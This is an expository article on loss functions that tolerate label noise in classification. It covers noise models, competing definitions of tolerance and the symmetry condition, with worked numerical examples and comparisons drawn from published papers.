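# Noise-tolerant loss functions for classification: the risk-minimisation definition and its limits

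## Training a classifier when some of the data are wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to the animal it shows, or a scanned page to "letter" or "invoice". Classifiers learn from examples labelled with their class, and in many large datasets some of those labels are wrong. Training uses a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the classifier's output fits a label, and the choice of formula affects how much the wrong labels harm the classifier. A loss function is noise-tolerant if minimising its expected value on partly mislabelled data gives a classifier as accurate as clean data would give. This guarantee depends on assumptions about how the labels became wrong. It also applies to the average loss over all possible data, which nobody can compute from a finite training set.

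### A classifier and its output

Suppose a classifier f sorts photographs into K = 3 classes: cat, dog and horse. Each photograph x has a label y. The classifier is a neural network that first computes a raw score for each class. For one photograph of a cat, the scores are 3.8 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 0 for horse. The softmax function, the usual last step of such a network, turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The powers are about 44.7, 4.1 and 1, and their sum is 49.8, so the output is u = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, here cat. We write u_y for the probability that the classifier assigns to the class given by the label y.

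### Four loss functions

A loss function L takes the classifier's output f(x) and the label y and returns a number L(f(x), y), which is small when the two agree. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the predicted class matches the label and 1 if it does not. Its average is the error rate, which is what most users care about. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, explain that practitioners rarely minimise it directly because the resulting optimisation problem is neither convex nor smooth and is, in general, computationally hard. A small change to a network's weights usually leaves every prediction unchanged, so the 0-1 loss doesn't indicate how to adjust them.

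Practitioners therefore train with smoother substitutes. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) compare three of them in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. Cross-entropy, the standard choice, is the negative logarithm of u_y. The other two measure the distance between the output and the vector that has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Mean absolute error sums the absolute differences, and squared error sums their squares. The formulas below follow because the probabilities sum to 1. In them, ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities.

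Now suppose two photographs of cats both produce the output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The first has the label "cat", but someone has mislabelled the second as "horse".

| Loss | Formula | Label "cat" (correct) | Label "horse" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 0 if the prediction matches y, else 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | −log u_y | 0.105 | 3.912 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 − 2u_y | 0.200 | 1.960 |
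| Squared error | ‖u‖² + 1 − 2u_y | 0.017 | 1.777 |

The classifier is right about both animals, but all four losses are high for the second photograph because they compare the output with the label, which is wrong. Ratios within a row are a poor way to compare the losses, since squared error is close to zero for any good fit. The important difference is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the loss from a wrong label keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct answer. If the probability of "horse" for the second photograph drops from 0.02 to 0.001 and then to one in a million, cross-entropy rises from 3.9 to 6.9 and then to 13.8. Over the first of those drops, mean absolute error rises only from 1.96 to 1.998, and neither it nor squared error can ever exceed 2.

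Some later papers, including *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025), write mean absolute error as 1 − u_y. This halves every value but doesn't change which classifier has the lowest average loss.

### Risk and its minimiser

The population risk of a classifier f is its expected loss, E[L(f(x), y)], over the distribution of the data. That distribution is unknown in practice, so training uses the empirical risk, the average loss over the n training examples. The model class is the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as those given by every setting of the weights in a particular network. A minimiser is a classifier in the model class with the lowest risk, and there may be more than one.

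A small example shows how a wrong label can change the minimiser. The model class contains only two classifiers. For every photograph of a cat, classifier A outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and classifier B, which is less confident, outputs (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The training set consists of ten photographs of cats. The table gives the empirical risks when all ten labels are correct and when one is "horse" instead.

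| Loss | A, all correct | B, all correct | A, one wrong | B, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.486 | 0.431 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.540 |
| Squared error | 0.017 | 0.060 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With correct labels, A is the minimiser under all three smooth losses. With one wrong label in ten, B becomes the minimiser under cross-entropy. A remains the minimiser under mean absolute error by a clear margin and under squared error by a very small one. Under the 0-1 loss, the two classifiers have the same risk with or without the wrong label, so both are minimisers. Both also predict "cat" for all ten photographs, so the switch from A to B under cross-entropy does not reduce accuracy here, though it might in a richer model class.

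The same figures are population risks if one in ten of all cat photographs carries the label "horse". The empirical risk on a small sample can be quite different. Ten photographs drawn from that population will contain no wrong labels about 35% of the time, and three or more about 7% of the time. With enough examples, relative to the complexity of the model class, the minimiser of the empirical risk closely approximates the minimiser of the population risk. Wrong labels affect how many examples are enough.

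### Kinds of corruption

The simplest model of wrong labels is uniform label noise, often called symmetric noise in the literature. Each label flips with the same probability η, the flip rate, and a flipped label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. With η = 0.3 and three classes, the label on a photograph of a cat stays "cat" with probability 0.7 and becomes "dog" or "horse" with probability 0.15 each.

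Under class-conditional noise, also called asymmetric noise, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the correct class. For example, a cat might be labelled "dog" 40% of the time while a horse always keeps its correct label. With K classes, a K-by-K table of probabilities fully describes the noise. Experimenters often use this kind of noise to imitate plausible mistakes. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) follows an established recipe that relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps the labels of cats and dogs, each with probability 0.4.

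Under input-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label can vary within a class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) models this noise as a distribution of the noisy label given both the correct label and the input, so a blurred photo of a cat at dusk can have a higher flip probability than a sharp one in daylight. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, regard class-conditional and input-dependent noise as more realistic than uniform noise. Uniform noise is still the natural starting point because it has only one parameter.

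The kind of noise can matter as much as the amount. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a message, and corrupted some of its training labels. Replacing 20% of the labels with a random other option lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing 20% with the option that models trained on uncorrupted labels most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. The exact sizes deserve little weight because each figure comes from one training run and the confusable pairs came from the test items, which may exaggerate the gap.

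Some examples have no correct label, although everything above assumes that they do. If the only classes are cat, dog and horse, no label is right for a photograph of a leopard, but somebody may well have labelled it "cat". *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) calls this open-set noise, in which the bad examples come from an unknown distribution and receive arbitrary labels. A flip rate cannot describe this kind of noise, because there is no correct class for the label to have flipped from.

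A more general description handles both situations. With probability 1 − λ a training example comes from the clean distribution, and with probability λ, the outlier fraction, it comes from an outlier distribution Q. Q may produce leopards, blank images, or ordinary cats with wrong labels, so label noise is a special case. However, we must specify Q before we can calculate anything about the expected loss on the contaminated data.

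### Two ways of counting

A statement such as "50% label noise" is ambiguous, because experimenters corrupt labels in two ways. Some flip a fraction η of the labels and always choose a different class. Others pick a fraction p of the labels and redraw each one at random from all K classes. In the second procedure the random draw restores the correct label with probability 1/K, and only the remaining draws do any harm. The flip rate is therefore

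η = p(K − 1)/K.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, use this formula to pass from one description to the other. For K = 10 it simply takes a tenth off:

| Labels redrawn (p) | Labels actually wrong (η) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 100% | 90% |

In *NLNL*, Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019) call the noise "symm-inc" when the random draw includes the correct class and "symm-exc" when it doesn't. They report the first three rows of this table for their experiments on CIFAR-10. Some papers are less explicit about which convention they use. The two conventions differ most when there are few classes. With two classes, redrawing every label leaves half of them correct, while flipping every label leaves none correct. With a hundred classes, the two numbers are nearly equal.

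In the last row of the table, p = 1, so every label is drawn uniformly at random from the ten classes, whatever the photograph shows, and contains no information about the correct class. This corresponds to a flip rate of η = 0.9, or (K − 1)/K in general. At p = 0.9, the noise is severe but the labels still contain some information. In the outlier description, p corresponds to λ, and the outliers drawn from Q are ordinary inputs with labels chosen uniformly from all K classes.

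### Where wrong labels come from

People who label data make mistakes and disagree about where one class ends and the next begins. Ghosh and colleagues (2017) list human error, measurement error and labellers' subjective biases as causes of wrong labels, with crowdsourcing and the automatic use of web information as further causes in large datasets. Language models are a newer source. Khan and Misri took all their training labels from one model, and a second model from a different family gave different labels to 3.5% of the held-out items. Either model may be wrong on those items, so this figure is a rate of disagreement, not of error.

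*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives one of the most thorough recent estimates of label error in a long-used dataset. RVL-CDIP is a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Seven student annotators inspected every document over about two years and judged roughly 10.5% of the labels wrong. About half of these, 5.17% of the collection, are documents that fit none of the categories. Another 3.84% belong in a different category, and 1.49% fit two or more. Uniform noise describes these errors poorly, because the error rate runs from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, and 84% of the letters that received a corrected label turned out to be memos.

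The 10.5% figure depends on how the categories are defined. The original release came without definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write their own, and they describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear. Estimates also tend to be higher when the labels are checked more thoroughly. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reported errors in 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, after people checked the labels that an algorithm had flagged. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole set and found errors in about 12%, including the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

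## What it means for a loss to be noise-tolerant

Researchers define noise tolerance in several ways, and cross-entropy, for example, satisfies one definition but fails another. Below, R(f) is the population risk of a classifier f on clean data, and R_η(f) is its population risk when labels flip at rate η. We write f* for a minimiser of R and f*_η for a minimiser of R_η.

### Three definitions

The weakest definition, the one used so far, compares only error rates. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call risk minimisation under a loss noise-tolerant if

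P[f* predicts y] = P[f*_η predicts y],

where y is the correct label and both probabilities refer to clean data. The two classifiers may give different outputs, and may even make their mistakes on different inputs, as long as they make equally many. We call this *equal accuracy*.

*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a loss is robust if every minimiser f* of the clean risk also minimises the noisy risk, so that R_η(f*) ≤ R_η(f) for every f in the model class. We call this a *kept minimiser*.

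The strictest definition, from Talak and colleagues, compares the model's weights. If w* are the optimal weights on clean data and w*_λ the optimal weights at outlier fraction λ, the loss is noise-tolerant at λ when w*_λ = w*. We call this condition *identical weights*. The definition covers outliers of any kind, not only wrong labels.

If each risk has exactly one minimiser, as Hu and Ma assume, then identical weights imply that the minimiser is preserved, which in turn implies equal accuracy. The two stricter definitions are then nearly equivalent. They differ only because a network can compute the same function with different weights, for instance after two of its hidden units are swapped.

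Even if a minimiser of the clean risk also minimises the noisy risk, training on noisy labels may not find it, because other classifiers may minimise the noisy risk too. For example, under the 0-1 loss with two classes, flipping half of the labels at random gives every classifier a noisy error rate of 0.5. Every classifier then minimises the noisy risk, so training may return any of them. Olmin and Lindsten exclude this case by requiring a flip rate below (K − 1)/K for K classes.

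Other papers reverse the condition and require every minimiser of the noisy risk to minimise the clean risk too. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) both define noise tolerance this way. This direction is more useful to somebody who has only noisy data, because it concerns the classifier that training returns. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also use this definition in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, but they credit it to Manwani and Sastry, whose own definition requires only equal accuracy. The confusion is understandable, because Ghosh and colleagues (2017) describe a noise-tolerant loss in their introduction as one with the same minimiser on noisy and clean labels, then define it formally by equal accuracy and add that identical minimisers are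 sufficient.

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) handles ties by requiring the set of clean error rates reached by the clean minimisers to equal the set reached by the noisy minimisers. It also defines a stronger property, under which the clean and noisy risks rank any two classifiers in the same order. This is attractive because training usually stops short of a minimiser. For two classes, the paper proves that a loss has this stronger property exactly when it is symmetric, a condition that the next section derives.

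### What the definitions leave open

Whether a loss is noise-tolerant also depends on the data distribution, the model class, the kind of noise and the flip rate. Van Rooyen and colleagues apply the term to a pair of a loss and a model class, and require the equality to hold for every data distribution and every flip rate below one half. Talak and colleagues define tolerance at a particular λ, so a loss may be tolerant at 10% outliers but not at 40%.

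A loss can be called noise-tolerant for a particular distribution or for every distribution. A counterexample on a single artificial dataset refutes the second claim, but it doesn't show that the loss will fail on a given set of real data, such as photographs.

Even the clean distribution is partly a matter of choice. Suppose careful labellers call a blurred photograph "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" otherwise. We can treat these labels as clean and accept that the photograph has no certain label. Alternatively, following Manwani and Sastry, we can treat "cat" as the correct label and count the other 30% as noise. They point out that the noise-free sample is an idealisation that nobody needs to observe. The second reading makes the clean problem easier but the noise more complicated, because the flip rate depends on the photograph.

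### Squared error shrinks the weights

Squared error with a linear classifier can satisfy the equal-accuracy definition of noise tolerance without satisfying the stricter ones. Suppose the two classes are labelled y = −1 and y = +1. The classifier computes a real-valued score f(x) = w·x + b and predicts its sign. Training minimises the expected value of (f(x) − y)².

If labels flip at rate η, the average noisy label for an input with correct label y is

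(1 − η)y + η(−y) = (1 − 2η)y.

The least-squares solution depends on the labels only through their average products with the inputs. To write it down, add a constant 1 to each input so that b becomes one more weight. The clean solution is w* = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xy]. Replacing y by (1 − 2η)y gives

w*_η = (1 − 2η)w*.

At a flip rate of η = 0.3, every weight shrinks to 40% of its clean value, and an input that scored 0.9 now scores 0.36. Every score keeps its sign as long as η is below 0.5, so every prediction stays the same. Squared error therefore has equal accuracy, as Manwani and Sastry proved. It fails the other two definitions because the clean weights no longer minimise the noisy risk (unless they are all zero).

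The result requires the family of classifiers to contain the shrunken scores. Manwani and Sastry expected it to extend to any family, but it fails in the following example. Suppose training can choose only b in the score x + b, and the data are three equally likely points: 0 and 1 with label −1, and 1.3 with label +1. On clean data the best b is −1.1, so the classifier predicts +1 above 1.1 and gets all three points right. At a flip rate of 0.3 the best b is −0.9. The slope is fixed at 1, so the score cannot shrink. Instead, the threshold moves to 0.9, and the classifier gets the point 1 wrong.

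### Cross-entropy with an unrestricted model class

Cross-entropy also passes the equal-accuracy test under uniform noise if the model class contains every possible classifier. To see why, fix an input and let p_k be the probability that its clean label is k. The noisy label can be k in two ways. Either the clean label was k and survived, which has probability (1 − η)p_k, or it was something else and flipped to k, which has probability (1 − p_k)η/(K − 1). Adding the two gives the noisy probability

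q_k = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) p_k + η/(K − 1).

For an output u, the expected cross-entropy on noisy labels is −Σ q_k log u_k. This exceeds its value at u = q by Σ q_k log(q_k/u_k), which is never negative and is zero only when u = q, so the best output is q. An unrestricted model class can produce the best output for each input separately, so the noisy minimiser outputs q everywhere, just as the clean minimiser outputs p.

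It remains to compare their predictions. For any two classes j and k,

q_j − q_k = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) (p_j − p_k).

The factor in front is positive whenever η is below (K − 1)/K. The noise pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K but never changes their order, so the most probable class remains the same. For a photograph whose clean class probabilities are 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for horse, the noisy minimiser gives these outputs:

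| Flip rate | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.645 | 0.194 | 0.161 |
| 0.6 | 0.390 | 0.308 | 0.302 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At a flip rate of 0.6 the classifier still predicts "cat", but the lead over "dog" has fallen from 0.82 to 0.08. The outputs have changed, so cross-entropy fails both the kept-minimiser and the identical-weights definitions. Olmin and Lindsten prove that this is unavoidable for any strictly proper loss, meaning a loss that only the true class probabilities minimise. When noise changes those probabilities, the outputs that minimise the loss change too.

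They also illustrate the effect with a small neural network on an artificial two-class problem, stopping training early to limit overfitting. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the network reached 0.984 accuracy on clean test data, compared with 0.992 for one trained on clean labels, although its predictions were visibly less confident.

The argument extends beyond cross-entropy. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for each input, the output that minimises the expected loss predicts the most probable class. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that, for binary classification with an unrestricted model class, every such loss is robust to uniform noise by their definition.

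### Cross-entropy with a single adjustable threshold

The derivation fails if the classifier's output cannot be set separately for each input. Manwani and Sastry give an example that can be checked by hand. The data are three equally likely points on a line: 5 and 10 with label −1, and 11 with label +1. The classifier is sign(x + b), and only b is learned. The loss is log loss, ln(1 + exp(−y(x + b))), where y is the label. This is the same as two-class cross-entropy when the classifier gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−(x + b))).

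On clean data the best b is −10.51, so the threshold lies between 10 and 11 and all three predictions are right. At a flip rate of 0.3, the best b is −9.86, which moves the threshold below 10. The classifier then gets the point at 10 wrong, and accuracy falls to two thirds.

Setting the derivative of the risk to zero explains the shift. At the best b, the predicted probabilities of +1 at the three points must add up to the expected number of +1 labels. On clean data that number is 1. With noise it rises to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3, because there are more negative labels than positive ones to flip. The predicted probabilities must therefore add up to 0.3 more, which is possible only if all three scores rise together.

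| Predicted probability of +1 | Point 5 (−1) | Point 10 (−1) | Point 11 (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, clean labels | 0.004 | 0.376 | 0.620 |
| Threshold rule, flip rate 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.535 | 0.758 |
| Unrestricted model class, flip rate 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.700 |

Much of the increase should go to the point at 5, but that point is so far from the threshold that its probability hardly changes. Most of the increase goes to the two points near the threshold, which raises the probability at 10 above one half. An unrestricted classifier would output the values in the last row and classify every point correctly.

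The flip rate matters too. The same condition puts the threshold exactly at 10 when η is about 0.24, so on these data log loss has equal accuracy at a flip rate of 0.2 but not at 0.3. A slightly richer model class also helps. If training can choose the slope as well as b, the threshold at a flip rate of 0.3 is about 10.17 and all three predictions are right. But choosing both is not enough for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which support vector machines use. When Manwani and Sastry tried it, the threshold still moved from 10.4 to 8, and the classifier again got the point at 10 wrong.

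The problem with the three points on a line is general for linear classifiers. Van Rooyen and colleagues discuss a theorem of Long and Servedio on convex potentials, a family of losses that includes log loss. The theorem states that, for a linear model class, a straight line can separate some data perfectly, yet uniform noise on those data leaves the minimiser no better than random guessing.

### Why papers disagree about cross-entropy

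In *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, Novello and Tonello (2025) argue that much of the literature repeats a mistake when it states flatly that cross-entropy is not noise-tolerant. By their account, Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2017 that symmetric losses are noise-tolerant and observed that cross-entropy is not symmetric. Later authors concluded that cross-entropy is not noise-tolerant, which doesn't follow because symmetry is sufficient for tolerance but not necessary.

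They are right about the logic, and their theorem that cross-entropy has equal accuracy under uniform noise agrees with the derivation above. But their claim that it holds for any neural network architecture is too strong. A single-layer, two-class network is a linear classifier trained with log loss, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to it. The network must be flexible enough to output the noisy class probabilities, or at least to rank them correctly.

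Most of the disagreement about whether cross-entropy is noise-tolerant disappears once the definitions and model classes are stated. Talak and colleagues say it is not, which is correct under their identical-weights definition. Manwani and Sastry are also correct that it is not, because they use equal accuracy but restrict the model class. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) says that minimising cross-entropy on noisy labels typically yields a suboptimal classifier, which is true if "suboptimal" refers to the clean cross-entropy risk. For an input whose correct label is certain, the clean minimiser has a loss of 0. At a flip rate of 0.3, the noisy minimiser predicts the same class but assigns it a probability of 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.36.

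Hu and Ma's claim about cross-entropy is harder to reconcile with the derivation. They define tolerance by equal accuracy and place no explicit restriction on the model class, but still say that cross-entropy is not noise-tolerant. For uniform noise below (K − 1)/K, that claim is wrong unless they have some restriction in mind.

Practitioners still have good reason to distrust cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, Novello and Tonello report that its accuracy is 86% at 20% uniform noise and 59% at 80%. Their theorem concerns the minimiser of the population risk, and a large network trained on a finite dataset can end up far from that minimiser.

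### Tolerance says nothing about quality

A loss that is zero for every output and every label is noise-tolerant under any definition that allows ties. Every classifier minimises both its clean risk and its noisy risk, so the two sets of minimisers are identical and so are their error rates. Van Rooyen and colleagues use this example to point out that robustness alone does not make a learner useful.

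Requiring a unique minimiser excludes the zero loss, but the definition still admits losses that select bad classifiers. The reversed 0-1 loss for two classes, for example, assigns 1 to a correct prediction and 0 to a wrong one, so its minimiser is the worst classifier in the model class. Under uniform noise at a rate below one half, the worst classifier on clean data is also the worst on noisy data. Training therefore returns the same classifier, with the same accuracy, from clean or noisy data, and the loss meets the definition.

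Milder versions of this occur with losses used in practice. Manwani and Sastry compared four losses on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, after merging two of its three species to make a two-class problem. They trained linear classifiers on labels with added noise and tested them on the original labels. The table shows the accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten noisy versions of the data for each non-zero flip rate.

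| Flip rate | 0-1 loss | Squared error | Log loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 10% | 97.5 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| 20% | 97.1 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 89.5 |
| 30% | 97.1 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 83.7 |

Performance with squared error fell by only 2.5 points between no noise and 30% noise, while performance with log loss fell by 8.6. But log loss started six points higher, so to within rounding it did at least as well as squared error at every noise level. Tolerance compares a loss with its own result on clean data, so a user choosing between two losses also needs to know how good that result is. The dataset is small and the results vary by a point or two between runs, so the small drop for squared error is compatible with the theorem, which concerns an infinite sample.

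### Related properties with similar names

Classification calibration means that minimising a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, also minimises the 0-1 loss on the same data distribution. Noise tolerance instead concerns a single loss on two distributions. Ghosh and colleagues note in their 2014 paper that calibration results do not address robustness to label noise. The examples above show that neither property implies the other, since log loss is calibrated but not noise-tolerant with the threshold rule, and the zero loss is noise-tolerant but not calibrated.

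A calibrated loss is also noise-tolerant when the model class is unrestricted and the noise leaves the most probable class unchanged. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, use the term "immunity" for a closely related situation, in which minimising the noisy error rate also minimises the clean one. If noise turns the class probabilities (0, 1, 0) into (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the best prediction is still the second class. If it turns them into (0, 0, 1), minimising a calibrated loss leads the model to predict the third class, which is wrong.

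Noise tolerance concerns errors in the training data, and its definitions measure accuracy on unaltered inputs. In much of machine learning, "robustness" refers to performance on altered test inputs, such as a photograph in which someone has changed a few pixels to make the classifier wrongly label it "dog". A classifier trained with a noise-tolerant loss may still be easy to fool in this way.

In robust statistics, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of a sample that an adversary must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is defined for a finite sample and the worst possible replacements, whereas noise tolerance is defined for an expectation under an assumed kind of corruption. The two criteria can conflict. Talak and colleagues point out that squared error in regression is noise-tolerant when the outliers average to zero, even though a single extreme outlier in a finite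 sample can ruin the estimate.

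## How the guarantee follows from an assumed outlier distribution

The guarantee comes from a short formula for the risk on contaminated data. If D is the clean distribution, Q the outlier distribution and λ the outlier fraction, the training data follow the mixture (1 − λ)D + λQ. Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model. An expected value over a mixture is the weighted average of the expected values over its parts, so the contaminated risk of a classifier f is

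R_λ(f) = (1 − λ)R_D(f) + λR_Q(f),

where R_D(f) is its clean risk and R_Q(f) is its expected loss on the outliers alone.

### When the clean minimiser survives

A clean minimiser f* also minimises the contaminated risk exactly when every classifier f in the model class satisfies

λ(R_Q(f*) − R_Q(f)) ≤ (1 − λ)(R_D(f) − R_D(f*)).

The left side is how much switching from f* to f would reduce the loss from the outliers, and the right side is how much it would increase the loss from the clean data. The condition includes R_Q, so checking it requires knowing or assuming something about Q. Every guarantee of noise tolerance therefore depends on the outliers as well as the loss function.

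Three assumptions about the outlier risk are enough to satisfy the condition:

| Outlier risk | Contaminated risk | Outlier fractions tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: R_Q(f) = a | λa + (1 − λ)R_D(f) | λ below 1 |
| Lowest at the same classifier as R_D | Lowest at that classifier too | λ below 1 |
| Falling line: R_Q(f) = a − bR_D(f), with b > 0 | λa + (1 − λ − λb)R_D(f) | λ below 1/(1 + b) |

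If the outlier risk is constant, the outliers add the same amount to every classifier's risk and cannot affect the choice between them. Outliers also leave the best classifier unchanged if the same classifier minimises the risk on both the outliers and the rest of the data. This might be true of correctly labelled photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

A falling line, with slope −b, is more dangerous because classifiers with lower risk on clean data have higher risk on the outliers. Minimising the contaminated risk still minimises the clean risk as long as 1 − λ − λb is positive. At λ = 1/(1 + b), all classifiers have the same contaminated risk, and for larger λ the minimiser is the classifier with the highest clean risk.

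### Deriving the symmetry condition

Under uniform label noise, the outliers are ordinary inputs with wrong labels. Take an input x with correct label y. The noisy label is y with probability 1 − η and each of the other K − 1 classes with probability η/(K − 1), so the expected loss at x is

(1 − η)L(f(x), y) + η/(K − 1) × (sum of L(f(x), k) over all k ≠ y).

Let S(f(x)) be the sum of the losses over all K labels, including the correct one. The sum over the wrong labels is then S(f(x)) − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and collecting the terms in L(f(x), y) gives

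(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) L(f(x), y) + η/(K − 1) × S(f(x)).

Averaging over the clean distribution turns this into a formula for the noisy risk:

R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R_D(f) + η/(K − 1) × E[S(f(x))].

So far the derivation works for any loss. The last term is the only obstacle to noise tolerance, since it may favour a different classifier from the clean risk. It stops mattering if S(f(x)) equals the same constant C for every possible output. A loss with this property is symmetric, and its noisy risk is

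R_η(f) = Cη/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R_D(f).

The difference between the noisy risks of f* and any other f is therefore (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) times the difference between their clean risks. If this factor is positive, f* also minimises the noisy risk. Ghosh and colleagues proved this theorem for two classes in 2014 and extended it to any number of classes in 2017. With two classes, the noisy risk reduces to Cη + (1 − 2η)R_D(f).

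The factor is positive when the flip rate η is below 1 − 1/K. At that threshold, every label, including the correct one, appears with probability 1/K. The correct label is the most common one at lower flip rates and the rarest at higher ones, where risk minimisation selects the classifier that does worst on clean data.

The formula holds for each classifier separately, so the theorem needs no assumption about the clean distribution or the model class. The noisy and clean risks rank all classifiers in the same order, so they have the same set of minimisers. Van Rooyen and colleagues defined this order-preserving property, which is stronger than preserving a minimiser.

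This independence from the model class matters for the three points on a line at 5, 10 and 11, where label noise made log loss misclassify the point at 10. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(y(x + b))), is symmetric because its values for y = +1 and y = −1 sum to 1. Its best threshold on the same clean data is about 10.53, which classifies all three points correctly. The theorem implies that the threshold stays there at every flip rate below one half.

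### Which of the common losses are symmetric

Mean absolute error is 2 − 2u_k for label k. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the loss summed over all K labels is 2K − 2, whatever the classifier outputs. For cross-entropy, the sum is −Σ log u_k, which depends on the output and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The table gives both sums for three outputs when K = 3.

| Output | 0-1 loss | Mean absolute error | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
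|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 2 | 4 | 3.45 | 6.54 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 2 | 4 | 2.98 | 4.83 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 3.30 |

For cross-entropy and squared error, the sum is largest for the most confident output, so noise acts like a penalty on confidence. The first two rows are the outputs of classifiers A and B from the earlier example, in which one wrong label in ten gave the less confident B the lower cross-entropy. At a uniform flip rate of 0.2, B again has the lower cross-entropy (0.639, against 0.728 for A), but A still has the lower mean absolute error (0.54, against 0.68 for B).

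Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that this penalty can be separated out of any loss. They write the loss as

L(f(x), y) = [L(f(x), y) − S(f(x))/K] + S(f(x))/K.

The part in brackets is symmetric, since its sum over the labels is zero, and the remaining part does not depend on the label. Redrawing a fraction λ of the labels uniformly from all K classes multiplies the expected value of the symmetric part by 1 − λ and leaves the other part unchanged. More noise therefore gives the label-independent part more weight relative to the symmetric part in the choice of classifier. In a symmetric loss, the label-independent part is constant, so it does not affect that choice.

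A nearly symmetric loss still has a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues call the exact symmetry condition overly strict and prove a bound on the excess risk of losses that nearly meet it. The formula for R_η gives a simple bound of this kind. If S always lies within a range of width W, the clean risk of the noisy minimiser exceeds the lowest clean risk by at most ηW/(K − 1 − ηK).

Ghosh and colleagues (2017) show that for squared error, S lies between K − 1 and 2K − 2, so W = K − 1. With ten classes, the bound is 0.72 at a flip rate of 0.4. At a flip rate of 0.8 it is 7.2, which is useless because squared error never exceeds 2. The bound doesn't apply to cross-entropy, which has no finite W.

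### Ten classes at 40% and 80% noise

For K = 10 classes, the flip-rate threshold is 0.9. The factor that multiplies the clean risk is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 = 0.556 at a flip rate of 0.4 and 1 − 0.8 × 10/9 = 0.111 at 0.8. The constant C is 9 for the 0-1 loss and 18 for mean absolute error. The table compares two classifiers with clean error rates of 5% and 10%, and clean mean absolute errors of 0.20 and 0.40.

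| | η = 0 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.8 | η = 0.9 | η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on the clean risk | 1 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0 | −0.056 |
| Error rate, better classifier | 5.0% | 42.8% | 80.6% | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| Error rate, worse classifier | 10.0% | 45.6% | 81.1% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Mean absolute error, better classifier | 0.200 | 0.911 | 1.622 | 1.800 | 1.889 |
| Mean absolute error, worse classifier | 0.400 | 1.022 | 1.644 | 1.800 | 1.878 |

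At 80% noise, even the better classifier disagrees with four labels in five. It still has the lower risk, although its lead in error rate has shrunk from 5 percentage points to about half a point. At 90% the two are tied, and at 95% the worse classifier has the lower risk.

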